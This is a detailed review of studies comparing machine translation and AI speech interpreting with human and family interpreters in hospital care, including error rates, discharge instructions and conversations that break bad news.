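By 2024, Google's measured accuracy in Chinese had risen from 81% to 89.5%. Khoong reported that figure, and 94.6% for OpenAI's GPT, from a test on 50 real documents containing emergency instructions (*Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate for Translation of Patient-Specific Emergency*). Part of Google's rise may reflect easier texts, because the 2019 sample deliberately included more medication changes. Language models were not always more accurate than Google. In a 2024 study of patient instructions by Rao, McGee and Seideman, the older ChatGPT-3.5 mistranslated 24.2% of Vietnamese sentences, compared with 10.6% for Google (*A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate for the translation*).

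The newest models in this research date from late 2025. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 on translating 22 leaflets about vaccines and cancer into eight languages. No human rated the results. In the main test, *back-translation*, each model translated its own output back into English, and a program called LaBSE scored how close in meaning the result was to the original, from 0 to 1. The four models averaged between 0.92 and 0.99. Haitian Creole scored 0.955 and Spanish 0.954, so the wide gap between them in 2024 had disappeared on this measure.

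Anyaegbuna and colleagues had different models do the return translation, because a model might undo its own mistakes when translating back. The average score hardly changed. They also checked whether borrowed English medical words explained the high scores of languages that use many of them, such as Tagalog, and found no sign that they did.

The bigger problem is the measure itself. When the models translated the professionals' versions back into English, those versions scored only 0.92 to 0.94, while Claude's own translations scored 0.987. This is probably because machine translation stays closer to the English wording, so translating it back gives a closer match, though Claude may have been better than the professionals. Automatic scores can also miss the errors that matter most. *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*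 (Lammert, 2026) describes a University of Colorado study that compared several such scores with clinicians' reviews of Spanish translations. The scores often failed to register wrong medication instructions and missing warnings about when to come back. If "take with food" becomes "do not take with food", most of the words still match.

Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also note that the models may have seen the official translations in training, because the leaflets are public. When they shuffled the sentences to test for this, most results held up, but Claude's Tagalog score fell by 6%.

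Human raters still scored a language model below human translators in a recent test of Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste with little text online. In *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), human translations of 100 medical documents averaged 4.53 out of 5 for accuracy, and the model's averaged 4.18. The 0.35-point difference would fall outside the Seattle margin, but it is much smaller than the 1.86 points by which the Seattle machine trailed on adequacy in Somali. This comparison is rough because the languages and raters differ. Stronger models have come out since all of these tests, so the older error rates probably overstate how often the best current systems make mistakes in written translation.

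### What the patient would get otherwise

Most studies compare machine translation with professional translation, but few patients are offered a professional translation. Martos and colleagues report that it usually takes several days, and 90 to 120 minutes at best. Patients go home before then. In UCSF Action Research Center's *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS*, Khoong cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. The rest typically get instructions in English. Khoong therefore argues that hospitals should weigh the risk of a faulty translation against the risk of giving patients English instructions they cannot read, and supports considering machine translation for low-risk messages from English into Spanish.

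This argument is strong for Spanish. It is much weaker for a language in which most documents contain a serious error, because a patient may follow a fluent but wrong translation, whereas a patient who cannot read the page knows to ask someone. Taira and colleagues recommend giving the patient the English page and having a qualified interpreter go through it aloud, with the patient repeating back the main points. This avoids machine translation errors and catches misunderstandings immediately. But a patient who develops a fever at home that night and cannot remember what the interpreter said about it has only the English instructions to consult.

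## How often does AI interpreting of speech go wrong?

Researchers have tested machine translation much less on speech than on writing, and the two most recent comparisons with human interpreters seem to disagree. In August 2026, Feinberg and colleagues reported that Google Translate's voice mode made clinically significant errors in 33.3% of passages, compared with 4.8% for trained interpreters. Three months earlier, Singh and colleagues reported that LingualAI, the Houston app, conveyed medical terms and meaning about as well as certified interpreters.

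### Google Translate's voice mode

Feinberg and colleagues took 14 passages from recordings of doctors in outpatient clinics, each between 33 and 140 words long and full of "ah"s and false starts. In early 2026, an investigator read every passage into Google Translate on an iPhone, once for each of six languages. Trained interpreters recorded their own versions of the same passages. Professional translators who had not seen the originals then translated all the recordings back into English, and two researchers looked for differences from what the doctor had said. A clinician who did not know which versions came from the app judged whether each difference was clinically significant, meaning that it distorted or left out something medically meaningful, or made an instruction unsafe.

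| Language | Passages with a significant error, app (of 14) | Passages with a significant error, interpreter (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| All six | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 4 of 84 (4.8%) |

The app's error rate was 14.3% in Spanish and Vietnamese, which Feinberg and colleagues classed as common languages, and 42.9% in the other four. The Amharic interpreter made three of the four human errors. Without Amharic, the interpreters made one significant error in 70 passages and the app made 24.

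The 84 results provide less information than results from 84 different passages would, because they come from the same 14 passages in six languages. A rambling explanation that the app gets wrong in Arabic may well go wrong in Swahili too. If all 84 results were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the app's error rate would be about 23% to 43%. If a passage that failed in one language always failed in all six, there would be only 14 independent observations, and the interval would be about 9% to 58%. The actual uncertainty is somewhere between these two cases.

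The interpreters' lead holds despite this problem. In Burmese, the app made significant errors in eight separate passages and the interpreter made none. The test statistic in the results section implies that no interpreter, in any language, made a significant error in a passage that the app got right. If the app and the interpreters were equally good, a result of eight passages to none would occur less than 1% of the time.

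The exact rates are less certain. The abstract and the results section give different test statistics. The table of results also lists more clinically wrong passages than linguistically wrong ones in Burmese and Swahili, even though the clinician reviewed only passages where the researchers had already found a language error. Perhaps the linguistic column leaves out partial errors. Two researchers checked their agreement on 20 passages, then one coded the app's output and the other coded the interpreters', so a difference in strictness could have affected the comparison. A single clinician made every judgment of clinical significance and accepted "swelling" for "cyst", which another clinician might not have done.

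Parts of the study's design favoured the app. An investigator's speech, read from a page, is easier to recognise than that of a doctor talking in a clinic. The interpreters had taken four-week courses and none held national certification, so more experienced ones might have done better. But the app was at a disadvantage in having only one attempt at up to 140 words without a break, whereas a doctor who saw a garbled transcript would stop and repeat the sentence. The interpreters didn't have to cope with a live clinic, but they also couldn't ask the doctor what a muddled phrase meant.

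Google has since added Gemini 3.5 Live Translate to the app, and nobody has published a comparable test of the new version.

### LingualAI

Singh and colleagues tested LingualAI on three scripted ear, nose and throat consultations instead of real speech. Actors read 33 lines, 18 as the clinician in English and 15 as the patient in Spanish. LingualAI and two certified interpreters each translated every line from recordings. Nine bilingual clinicians then listened to the translations and scored them from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities, without being told which were LingualAI's. To show non-inferiority, the upper limit of the confidence interval for the difference in scores had to be below 0.30 points.

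| Quality | Interpreters' lead | Upper limit | Did the app pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 0.07 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Meaning | 0.13 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Completeness | 0.14 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Vocabulary | 0.18 | 0.32 | No |
| Grammar | 0.21 | 0.34 | No |
| Cultural appropriateness | 0.39 | 0.64 | No |
| Pacing | 0.40 | 0.55 | No |
| Clarity | 0.50 | 0.72 | No |
| Overall quality | 0.58 | 0.81 | No |
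| Prosody (rhythm and intonation) | 0.59 | 0.81 | No |
| Clinical confidence | 0.61 | 0.84 | No |
| Fluency | 1.13 | 1.49 | No |

The results for vocabulary and grammar are inconclusive because only the upper limits crossed the margin. The interpreters clearly led on the measures listed below those two in the table. When raters compared the two versions of a line for terminology, they preferred the human 17.5% of the time and the app 16.7%, and otherwise rated them equal. For fluency, they preferred the human 66.7% of the time and the app 7.9%.

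The app's overall result depends partly on the margin chosen and on which measures count as primary. With a margin of 0.20, as in the Seattle study of written instructions, the app would have passed only on terminology. Singh and colleagues list clarity as a primary measure in their results but as a voice measure in their methods. If clarity counts as primary, the app passed two of three primary measures; otherwise, it passed both.

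The raters agreed only modestly, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They had no practice round, and only four were still taking part by the third consultation. The figure may be low partly because so many scores were identical. On nine of the 12 qualities, at least three-quarters of the ratings were 5 out of 5, and when nearly every rating is the same, a few 4s can lower α sharply.

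Careless rating is a particular danger in a non-inferiority test because hiding a real difference helps the new method pass, whereas in an ordinary comparison it leaves the study without a finding. A tired clinician who ticks 5 for everything makes the app look as good as the interpreter. The large gap in fluency shows that these raters did not do that throughout, but they may have been more alert to an odd voice than to a slightly wrong verb.

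They could probably also tell which voice was synthetic. Singh and colleagues argue that this would have counted against the app, making its passes on meaning and terminology more impressive. That is plausible, but some clinicians may have wanted a tool developed at the researchers' own university to succeed. The imperfect blinding matters less for the delivery scores than it would in most studies, because a patient can also hear that the voice is synthetic.

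### Why both results can be right

Spanish is the only language that both studies tested. Google Translate made significant errors in two of 14 Spanish passages and the interpreter made none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the app's errors in Feinberg's study were in languages that Singh and colleagues did not test.

The speech was different too. LingualAI translated short, scripted lines such as "Are you still doing the Budesonide irrigations?" One passage given to Google Translate covers a cyst, a blood clot, an infection, swelling and possible blood tests in what is nearly a single sentence.

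The two studies also measured different things. Feinberg and colleagues counted passages with a significant error, while Singh and colleagues averaged impressions without counting errors. A rare but serious error may barely change an average, so readers cannot tell from the app's 0.13-point deficit on meaning whether any single line went badly wrong.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the system. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, medical interpreters scored translations of dialogue from 20 real consultations in Taiwan. GPT-4o's median accuracy score was 5 out of 5, and Google Translate's was 2. Both worked from typed transcripts, so this was not a full test of interpreting. The researchers also left out exchanges that all the systems had translated identically, which exaggerates the gap. UD Talk, a captioning app built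 mainly on Google's translation engine, was given the same dialogue read aloud, and its output matched Google Translate's translation of the typed text in 87% of exchanges. At least with a trained reader, the translation engine therefore affected accuracy far more than the speech recognition did.

If LingualAI's results hold up, its main weakness in Spanish is delivery, and how much that matters depends on the conversation. A flat voice does little harm in a medication check, because "Take one tablet twice a day" means the same in any tone and the patient can repeat it back. But if the voice stops after "cancer" in "We can't cure this cancer, but we can treat it", the patient may think the sentence is over and absorb nothing more. A hedge spoken too firmly can also sound like a certainty, and sympathy spoken in a mechanical rhythm can sound like indifference.

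The gap was slightly wider on the clinicians' lines, which matter most here. On those lines, the interpreters scored 4.82 for fluency and the app 3.63, according to the supplement *Stratified Results for Clinician and Patient Statements*. Singh and colleagues consider the 9.7-second delay short enough for people taking turns to speak, but in the scan case, the patient would spend those seconds watching the doctor's face without knowing what the doctor had said.

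### The patient's half of the conversation

Feinberg and colleagues tested only what doctors say. Older studies found that apps did worse with what patients say, which is a serious limitation when a patient may respond by asking how long they have to live.

*Evaluation of Commercially Available Machine Interpretation Applications for Simple Clinical Communication* (2023) reports the widest gap between apps and human interpreters. In February 2021, Lee, Khoong and colleagues played short recorded phrases from conversations around surgery into Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and iTranslate. They used 105 clinician phrases in English and 105 patient phrases in Spanish or Mandarin. Bilingual raters accepted 62% to 84% of the apps' translations from English, but only 36% to 41% of those into English. They accepted every human interpretation in both directions.

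The app translated one patient's question about needing a blood transfusion as "During the operation, I was not mathematically". A nurse would notice that something had gone wrong. When a patient said "I need to pee right now. Where is the bathroom?", the app translated only the second sentence, so the English gave no sign that the need was urgent.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the apps recognised spoken English better than other languages. Intonation was one difficulty. An app confused *por qué* ("why") with *porque* ("because"), which turned a question about a beeping machine into a statement.

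Two years later the apps were more accurate, at least in a simple case. *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations* (Brandenberger, Stedman and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of Google Translate from early 2023. A clinician and a professional interpreter acted out a visit by the parent of a feverish child, in five languages. The app interpreted between 76.1% (Spanish) and 91.7% (Arabic) of paragraphs correctly at the first attempt. Speakers could see a transcript of their own words and repeat a sentence up to twice if it looked wrong, which raised the final rates to between 83.5% (Urdu) and 95.4% (French). Translation from English was still more accurate than translation into it.

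Repetition helped only when the app had misheard. In Spanish, speakers caught and corrected 19 of 26 misinterpretations because they could see the wrong words on the screen. In Mandarin, 12 of 17 went unnoticed, often because the app had heard correctly but translated badly, which the speaker could not see. The app turned an Urdu-speaking parent's "2 or 3 extra" nappies into "between one and 2000". It also addressed people informally and by first name in every language, which matters more when discussing a death than a minor illness.

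Live clinics show a similar pattern. In *Using Voice-to-Voice Machine Translation to Overcome Language Barriers in Clinical Communication* (Hudelson and Chappuis, 2024), staff in Geneva used Microsoft Translator in 52 ordinary consultations. They met their goals far more often than they were satisfied with the communication. When patients spoke European languages, staff felt they had understood the patient well enough in 88% of consultations, and thought the patient had understood them in the same percentage. With other languages, they felt they had understood the patient in only 39% of consultations, but thought the patient had understood them in 56%. These figures are the staff's own impressions, and nobody checked the translations.

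The gap between interpreting clinicians' speech and interpreting patients' speech may since have closed in Spanish. LingualAI was non-inferior on terminology and meaning for both. No comparable result exists for the languages in which Geneva's staff had the most trouble.

### What the reviews found

Systematic reviews have had few studies to draw on. Karakus, Strechen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging language gaps in healthcare*, screened 2,867 studies of neural machine translation in clinical settings and found ten that qualified, six of them on interpreting. They found that accuracy was lower in low-resource languages and concluded that the tools were not ready for widespread clinical use because critical errors were possible. An earlier review by Genovese, Borna and colleagues (2024), *Artificial intelligence in clinical settings*, covered translation and interpreting together. Briva-Iglesias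 cites it, among other work, to support the view that professional interpreters outperform most digital tools when care is complex.

Cronin, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *The patient-safety implications of AI-based communication with migrants in general practice*, looked for studies of AI in live consultations with refugees and migrants. Only five qualified, all based on what clinicians and migrants reported. They found no evidence that anyone had tested Google Translate for patient safety in this use, but in one Irish study they cite, 61% of participating general practitioners used it with patients who spoke limited English.

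These conclusions are based largely on systems that their makers have since replaced, and none of the clinical tests used the new direct speech models from OpenAI and Google. The reviews are better evidence of how little testing has been done than of what the best current system can do.

### Conversations that nobody has tested

No published study appears to have tested AI interpreting in conversations where a clinician gives a grave diagnosis, discusses how a patient will die, or tells a family about a death.

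Existing studies mostly avoid conversations similar to breaking the news of a diagnosis or death. Hudelson and Chappuis asked staff not to use the app where they expected an emotionally charged discussion or had to obtain informed consent. That was a sensible precaution, but it means even the 54% satisfaction rate comes from the easier consultations. Lee and colleagues worked in a quiet room with phrases of one to three sentences. Brandenberger and colleagues had two calm professionals taking turns. Singh and colleagues included some empathic statements in their scripts, but as separate recorded lines, with nobody interrupting or crying.

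In the scan case, the daughter might ask questions before the app had finished, while her mother stopped halfway through a sentence. No study measures how often an app loses track of who is speaking in such a conversation, or whether an early mistake still misleads the family many minutes later.

The closest evidence comes from psychiatry. *The Use of Automated Machine Translation to Translate Figurative Language* (2022) compared two interviews with each of six patients. In one, an English-speaking psychiatrist talked to the patient through a human interpreter. In the other, a Spanish speaker conducted the interview and software translated it. Patients spoke more and used more figurative language in the interviews translated by software, probably largely because they were speaking directly with someone who knew their language. The researchers corrected the transcripts by hand, which removed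 the speech recognition errors that distressed speech might cause.

Otherwise there is only advice, such as the warning in LOROS's hospice guide, *Supporting people with limited English in their end of life care*, that translation apps may not cope with the specialised language of palliative care. That warning is not based on a test of current systems. In a 2026 research agenda, Lynch, Witt and Fernandez say that the effects of AI language services on patients' trust and comprehension still need study.

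Error rates may be higher in these conversations than in routine ones. In Geneva, people who were stressed or rushed spoke less fluently, and the app then made more mistakes. Lee and colleagues suggest that anxious patients hesitate and use more filler words, which a human interpreter would ignore but an app may translate or mistake for the end of a sentence. It is unknown how much worse current systems would do in these conversations, and they may handle hesitation much better than the 2021 apps did.

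Researchers could measure how often AI interpreting goes wrong, without experimenting on dying patients, by repeating the Mayo Clinic simulation in which clinicians told an actor that a cancer had progressed, this time with an app in place of the interpreter. The study would also need a comparison group with human interpreters, because they also make mistakes in conversations like these.

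## How good is the human alternative in practice?

The trained interpreters in Feinberg's comparison made a clinically significant error in 4.8% of passages, but they worked from recordings, with no family present. Interpreters in hospitals have a harder job, and many patients who need one get a relative or nobody instead. An app would replace this mix of hospital interpreters, relatives and no interpreter at all, so that is the right comparison.

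### Ten conferences in intensive care

Pham and colleagues (2008) recorded ten family conferences, all with certified interpreters, in intensive care units at two hospitals in Washington State. They chose conferences where the end of life was likely to be discussed. Other certified interpreters later translated the non-English speech so the researchers could compare what each person said with what the interpreter passed on.

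Kleinpell (2008), in *How Effective is Communication in the ICU*, gives the counts. The interpreters altered 322 of 583 passages, or 55%, and did so about as often with clinicians' speech (54%) as with families' (58%). According to Pallimed's *Alterations of content of family meetings by medical interpreters* (2008), a post on a palliative care blog, the team judged 77% of the alterations potentially significant. That meant they could affect a goal of the conference, such as giving accurate information, building rapport or learning what the patient would have wanted. Of those, 93% interfered with the goal and the rest helped. Multiplying the three figures gives

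0.55 × 0.77 × 0.93 ≈ 0.39

so about four passages in ten reached the listener changed in a way that could do harm.

Pham's team sorted the alterations into four types. A *substitution* replaces one meaning with another, as when a doctor described "a very rapidly progressing cancer" and the interpreter told the family that it "starts gradually". An *omission* leaves something out. In JONS's *Lost in Translation*, the cancer researcher Butow gives the example of a doctor who said to take the tablets every day "for them to work", and an interpreter who left out the reason. An *addition* inserts something new, as when a patient at a routine clinic visit complained of a gooey, itchy eye and the interpreter told the doctor that the eyes were also a little blurry. The interpreter also left out the gooeyness, and Pham's team would have called the combination an *editorialization*, their term for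 a passage with at least two of the other types. Other researchers use that word for an interpreter's own opinions, so its counts aren't comparable between studies that define it differently.

Some alterations look minor on paper but change the meaning of a question. One doctor asked a woman whether she and her husband had talked, before he got sick, about what his wishes might be. The interpreter asked whether they had talked about "what was awaiting him", so the doctor would learn nothing from her answer about whether her husband would have wanted life support.

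"Alteration" here covers more than "error" does in the AI studies. Feinberg and colleagues looked for medically meaningful errors. Pham's team also counted omitted expressions of sympathy, harsh statements that the interpreter softened, and prognoses that became more or less explicit. If an app dropped "I'm so sorry to have to tell you this", Pham's team would have counted it, but Feinberg's might not have. The 55% therefore can't be compared with the app's 33.3%, and nobody knows how an app would have done in those ten conversations. Pallimed also warns against making too much of the exact percentages, because the sample was small and the coding subjective.

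Human interpreters do much better when the conversation is routine. At the same medical centre, researchers recorded 38 ordinary primary care visits, leaving out cancer, new diagnoses and anything to do with dying. The interpreters altered 31% of utterances, but only 5% of all utterances contained a clinically significant alteration, and a fifth of those alterations were helpful. In intensive care, about 42% of utterances contained a clinically significant alteration. Staffing may explain part of the difference, because the clinic employed its interpreters and the intensive care units got theirs from an agency. But it can't explain all of it, because in *Alterations in Spanish Language Interpretation During Pediatric Critical Care Family Meetings* (2017), interpreters employed by a children's hospital altered 56% of utterances, almost exactly the rate Pham found.

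The same study found more alterations in longer utterances and advises doctors to stay under 20 words. Dunbar, summarising a small study of ward rounds with a Spanish interpreter, reports that omissions rose from 35% when the clinician paused after one sentence to 81% after three or more. Much of what looks like bad interpreting therefore comes from doctors talking for too long. Software has an advantage here because it doesn't forget the start of a speech, but long, rambling passages also caused problems for Feinberg's app.

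### Less information and less comfort

Even a perfectly accurate interpreter would not solve the problem of time. Thornton, Pham and colleagues (2008), in *Families with limited English proficiency receive less information and support*, compared ten interpreted intensive care conferences with 51 in which everyone spoke English. The ten seem to be the ones Pham analysed, since both papers report nine physicians and 70 family members, so the two studies do not confirm each other independently.

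The interpreted conferences lasted 26.3 minutes on average and the others 32, a difference that could be due to chance. But clinicians spoke for only 10.9 minutes in the interpreted conferences, compared with 19.6 in the others. Interpreters took up 7.9 minutes. Subtracting these times leaves about 7.5 minutes for families with an interpreter to speak, compared with about 12.4 for English-speaking families.

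Clinicians also made fewer supportive statements in the interpreted conferences. They less often told families that their input was valuable, tried to ease their emotional burden, or showed that they were listening. The Hospitalist's *Language Barriers Present Obstacle during ICU Family Meetings* notes that the researchers had only sound recordings, so they would have missed gestures such as a hand on a shoulder. It adds that they could not separate the effects of language from those of culture or account for each case's complexity. Doctors in Australia showed a similar pattern when speaking to patients with newly diagnosed incurable cancer. They spoke 1,443 words to immigrants with interpreters and 2,246 to Anglo-Australians.

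When an interpreter waits for each speaker to finish, everything is said twice, so a doctor can say only about half as much unless the meeting is longer. An app that works in turns has the same problem, and LingualAI's 9.7-second delay would make it worse. Direct models that start translating while the doctor is still speaking could save some of that time. It is less clear whether doctors would then make the supportive statements they now leave out. A faster interpreter should help if doctors omit them for lack of time, but not if they find it awkward to console someone through a third party.

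### Professionals, relatives and nobody

Flores and colleagues (2012) recorded 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to two children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. Some had a professional interpreter, some had an ad hoc one, and some had none, which left the doctor and family to rely on what they knew of each other's language. The table draws on *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, a review of such studies. "False fluency" means using a word that is wrong or doesn't exist in the language.

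| | Professional | Ad hoc | No interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 20 | 27 | 10 |
| Share of errors with potential clinical consequences | 12% | 22% | 20% |
| Share of errors that were omissions | 42% | 46% | 54% |
| Share of errors that were false fluency | 14% | 32% | 36% |

Errors made by ad hoc interpreters were about as likely to matter as errors made with no interpreter. A relative may still be of some use, because these figures are shares of errors, and visits without an interpreter may have contained more errors or less conversation. But the finding weakens the common assumption that a bilingual relative is nearly as good as a professional.

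Training made a bigger difference than professional status. Interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, 2% of which had potential consequences. Those with less training made a median of 33 errors, 12% of which had potential consequences. That is about one potentially consequential error in every four visits for the better-trained group and about four in every visit for the other. These estimates are rough because multiplying a median by a percentage does not give an average. Years of experience made no measurable difference.

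These comparisons rest on 20 visits, and interpreters were not randomly assigned to training, so more diligent people may have taken longer courses. The interpreters in the routine clinic study did well after a course of only 40 hours, but they also had weekly supervision, monthly classes and at least five years' experience in the job. Still, if interpreters need about 100 hours of training, there is a shortage of qualified ones. Flores told Reuters, in *Interpreters in ER may help limit medical errors*, that few training programmes were that long.

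### How often an interpreter comes

The evidence above concerns patients who had someone to interpret. *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments* pooled 32 studies from English-speaking emergency departments, with 65,736 participants, and found that only 29% of encounters that needed a professional interpreter had one. The rate was 49% for children and 16% for adults. It was 33% in the United States and 14% elsewhere.

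Figures like these often come from medical records, and clinicians don't always write down that an interpreter was there. *The Utility of Dot Phrases and SmartPhrases in Improving Physician Documentation* reports that an emergency department recorded an interpreter in 43% of its initial assessments before it added a prompt to the template, and in 97% afterward. A jump that large suggests that many doctors had already been using interpreters without recording it, though the prompt may also have led some to start calling them.

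Results from direct observation are more favourable. *Unveiling the gaps* (Jiang, Sats and colleagues, 2025) placed observers in two New York emergency departments and found that staff gave spoken discharge instructions in the wrong language to only 12% of patients who preferred a language other than English. However, the observers worked only from 8:30 am to 8:30 pm, and the staff knew someone was watching.

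Interpreter use also varies widely within one hospital stay. According to *Use of Professional Interpreters for Patients With Limited English Proficiency Undergoing Surgery*, 88% of 117 surgical patients had an interpreter on record at least once, 53% had one in the first 24 hours, and only four patients had one at discharge. Even allowing for some under-recording, the system seems to provide interpreters for set occasions and leave patients to get by in between. A palliative care study cited in *The effect of language discordance on the experience of palliative care* found the same division, with interpreters used for consent and diagnosis and relatives for all other visits, where a patient can still ask how long she has left.

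Staff often didn't call an interpreter even when one was available. The same review cites research in which most palliative care centres had access to interpreters, in person or remotely, but largely didn't use them. In *Increasing in-person medical interpreter utilization in the NICU*, staff on a neonatal intensive care unit reported that parents were missing updates in their own language despite the interpreting resources available. Sometimes the team may not have the patient's language in mind. *Inclusion of Language Preference in Clinical One-Liners* examined 2,336 admissions of patients who preferred another language, and only 21% of the admission notes mentioned this preference in the opening line. Interpreter use was 16% higher when the opening line mentioned it.

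Most of this research records whether an interpreter came but not how long the family waited, so the little evidence on delay comes from interviews. In *How do general practitioners experience providing care to refugees*, Danish general practitioners said that the lack of an interpreter often means booking a new appointment. *Communication in the neonatal ICU for Spanish speaking parents* describes one family who did not know that doctors were in the unit at night, and had not seen or spoken to one in weeks.

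Finding an interpreter is even harder for rare languages. *Ethical approaches for end of life communication* describes a man in his nineties who spoke Karen, a language of Myanmar and Thailand, and who was on a ventilator with sepsis. At first, staff could not find an interpreter, in person or remotely. His son spoke no English and his grandsons spoke some. The family agreed to a do-not-resuscitate order, but staff were unsure whether they had understood it. An app may not help in such cases, because a language with few interpreters often has little training data too.

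Cost is a weaker excuse for a hospital than for a small hospice. Interpreting a 26-minute family conference by telephone costs about $50 to $130 at the prices Haynes gives.

In at least some hospitals, even fewer patients receive written instructions in their own language. The 8% figure Khoong cites comes from *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions* by Austad, Lee and colleagues (2025). They reviewed the records of 100 patients who preferred a language other than English and were discharged from one New England hospital between 2017 and 2022. Eight had received instructions in their preferred language. These went to four of the 20 Spanish speakers and to none of the 20 patients in a mixed group whose languages included Arabic, Somali and Polish.

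Austad and colleagues sampled each of five language groups equally, however many patients it had, so the 8% is not the hospital's overall rate. If Spanish speakers were the largest group, the overall rate was higher. Other hospitals do better: the emergency department that introduced the prompt gave 62% of patients written instructions in their own language, though nearly all those patients spoke Spanish or Chinese, and Jiang and colleagues put the share in New York at around half. In the records Austad and colleagues examined, the sections on when to come back were also worse for patients who didn't speak English, scoring 80.5% of the maximum against 88.8% for English speakers, so even a perfect translation would have given these patients less than English speakers received.

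### When relatives carry the news

Relatives do a large share of the interpreting in cancer care. In *Interpretation in consultations with immigrant patients with cancer*, a study of Australian patients newly diagnosed with incurable disease, relatives alone interpreted in 43% of interpreted consultations, professionals alone in 35%, and both together in 18%. *Should culture affect practice* examined how both kinds of interpreter conveyed discussions of prognosis. They left out or changed the meaning of half of what doctors said about it and 59% of what patients said.

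Some interpreters change the message because they lack skill, and some do it deliberately. In one case Butow describes, a doctor wanted a patient to know that she had stage IIIA lung cancer, which is locally advanced, but the interpreter told her it was at an "initial stage". Relatives also asked professional interpreters to withhold the prognosis, saying it would only scare the patient. Patients often noticed and said they wanted the truth, according to JONS. *Family interpreters can cause harm* describes a family that turned down a free interpreter. The interpreter found out that they did not want the patient to learn her diagnosis.

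Not every patient wants to hear a prognosis, and a relative may know this better than the doctor. The oncologists DeCarli and Marron accept that a patient may choose to be shielded, but argue that a professional interpreter helps ensure that the choice is the patient's and not a relative's. When a relative interprets, the doctor can't tell which of them made the choice. In *The experience of interpreter access and language discordant clinical encounters*, one Australian clinician admits, "We do not know what is being said." The clinicians in that study still used relatives, because they were there and could tell them things no interpreter could, such as whether the patient was more confused than usual.

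An app may mistranslate "incurable", but not to protect the patient, as a relative might when interpreting for their mother. This is an advantage over a relative, but not over a professional interpreter who refuses requests to shield the patient.

The case against using relatives as interpreters is strongest when the relative is a child. *Linguistic Barriers in U.S. Neuropsychological Assessment* calls this *language brokering* and notes that it often puts the child in a position of unequal power. The Danish doctors said they let children interpret only trivial things, such as booking an appointment. If the daughter in the scan case were 12, she would have to find the words to tell her mother that the cancer was killing her. Her mother could hardly ask, through her, how much pain to expect. The objection doesn't depend on proof of lasting psychological damage, which would be hard to separate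 from the damage of losing a parent. Almost any app would be better, provided it spared the child and somebody checked afterwards what the mother had understood.

### What the machine would replace

Whether an app improves matters depends on whom it displaces. Suppose that professionals interpret 29% of conversations, as in the emergency studies, and that relatives or nobody cover the rest. Take Feinberg's error rates of 33.3% for the app and 4.8% for trained interpreters, and call the error rate without a professional *r*. Using the app for everyone then reduces errors only if

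0.333 < 0.29 × 0.048 + 0.71 × *r*

which requires *r* to be above about 45%. If the app only fills in where no professional would have come, it is enough for *r* to be above 33%. In Spanish, where the app made significant errors in 14.3% of passages and the interpreter in none, the two thresholds are about 20% and 14%.

The inputs come from different settings and an app that Google has since upgraded, so the numbers are only illustrative. Nobody seems to have measured *r*, the figure that matters most, in the same way. Some patients already use their phones instead of interpreters. One parent in *Escalating Concerns in Paediatric Hospital Care* had never considered asking for an interpreter: "Cause I have my phone."

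People who favour AI interpreting can fairly cite this evidence. Certified professionals changed more than half of what they heard in the most important conversations, and most emergency patients who needed a professional interpreter didn't get one. An AI interpreter that is always available could be better than a frightened grandson even if it isn't as good as the best human interpreter.

Interpreters draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. In its *Public Comment on the Critical Importance of Language Access in Healthcare*, sent to the US Commission on Civil Rights in April 2025, NCIHC acknowledges that professionals leave things out and treats this as a reason for national training standards and for Medicare and Medicaid to pay for interpreting. It calls AI a tempting "quick fix". The council has an interest in this position, as vendors do in the opposite one, but Flores's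 results on training support it. The evidence on long utterances also supports it, since hospitals can, at almost no cost, have doctors pause after each sentence and speak to the interpreter before a serious conversation.

Better pay and training would do little, however, where interpreters were available but staff did not call them. An app that is easier to reach than an interpreter could help there, but staff could also start using it in place of interpreters they would otherwise have called. A hospital can find out which is happening by comparing its interpreter bookings before and after it introduces the app.

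## What does telling someone a diagnosis or a death demand of an interpreter?

Doctors learn to break bad news as a series of tasks, only one of which is stating the news. The best-known series is *SPIKES*, a six-step protocol for cancer doctors that Baile, Buckman and colleagues (2000) published. The letters stand for setting, perception, invitation, knowledge, empathy, and strategy and summary. Baile and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive the protocol entirely from data, though it closely matches what patients and professionals had already recommended. They had in mind a doctor and a patient who share a language.

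### The six steps through an interpreter

*Setting* means finding a private place, sitting down, silencing the pager, having tissues ready and asking whom the patient wants in the room. In the scan case, the doctor has to ask the mother whether she wants her daughter to stay, and the daughter can't reasonably interpret that question. The doctor should also keep eye contact with the patient, so an interpreter should sit where the two can still see each other. A tablet takes up less room than a person, but the doctor has to look away from the patient to check its transcript.

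The doctor then finds out what the patient already knows (*perception*), with a question such as "What have you been told about your medical situation so far?" The interpreter has to pass on the answer without polishing it. Suppose the mother says the scan showed *una manchita*, "a little spot". If the interpreter turns this into "a lesion", the doctor will think the mother understands more than she does. An interpreter who wants to sound professional could make that mistake, and so could software like LingualAI that tidies speech with a medical vocabulary.

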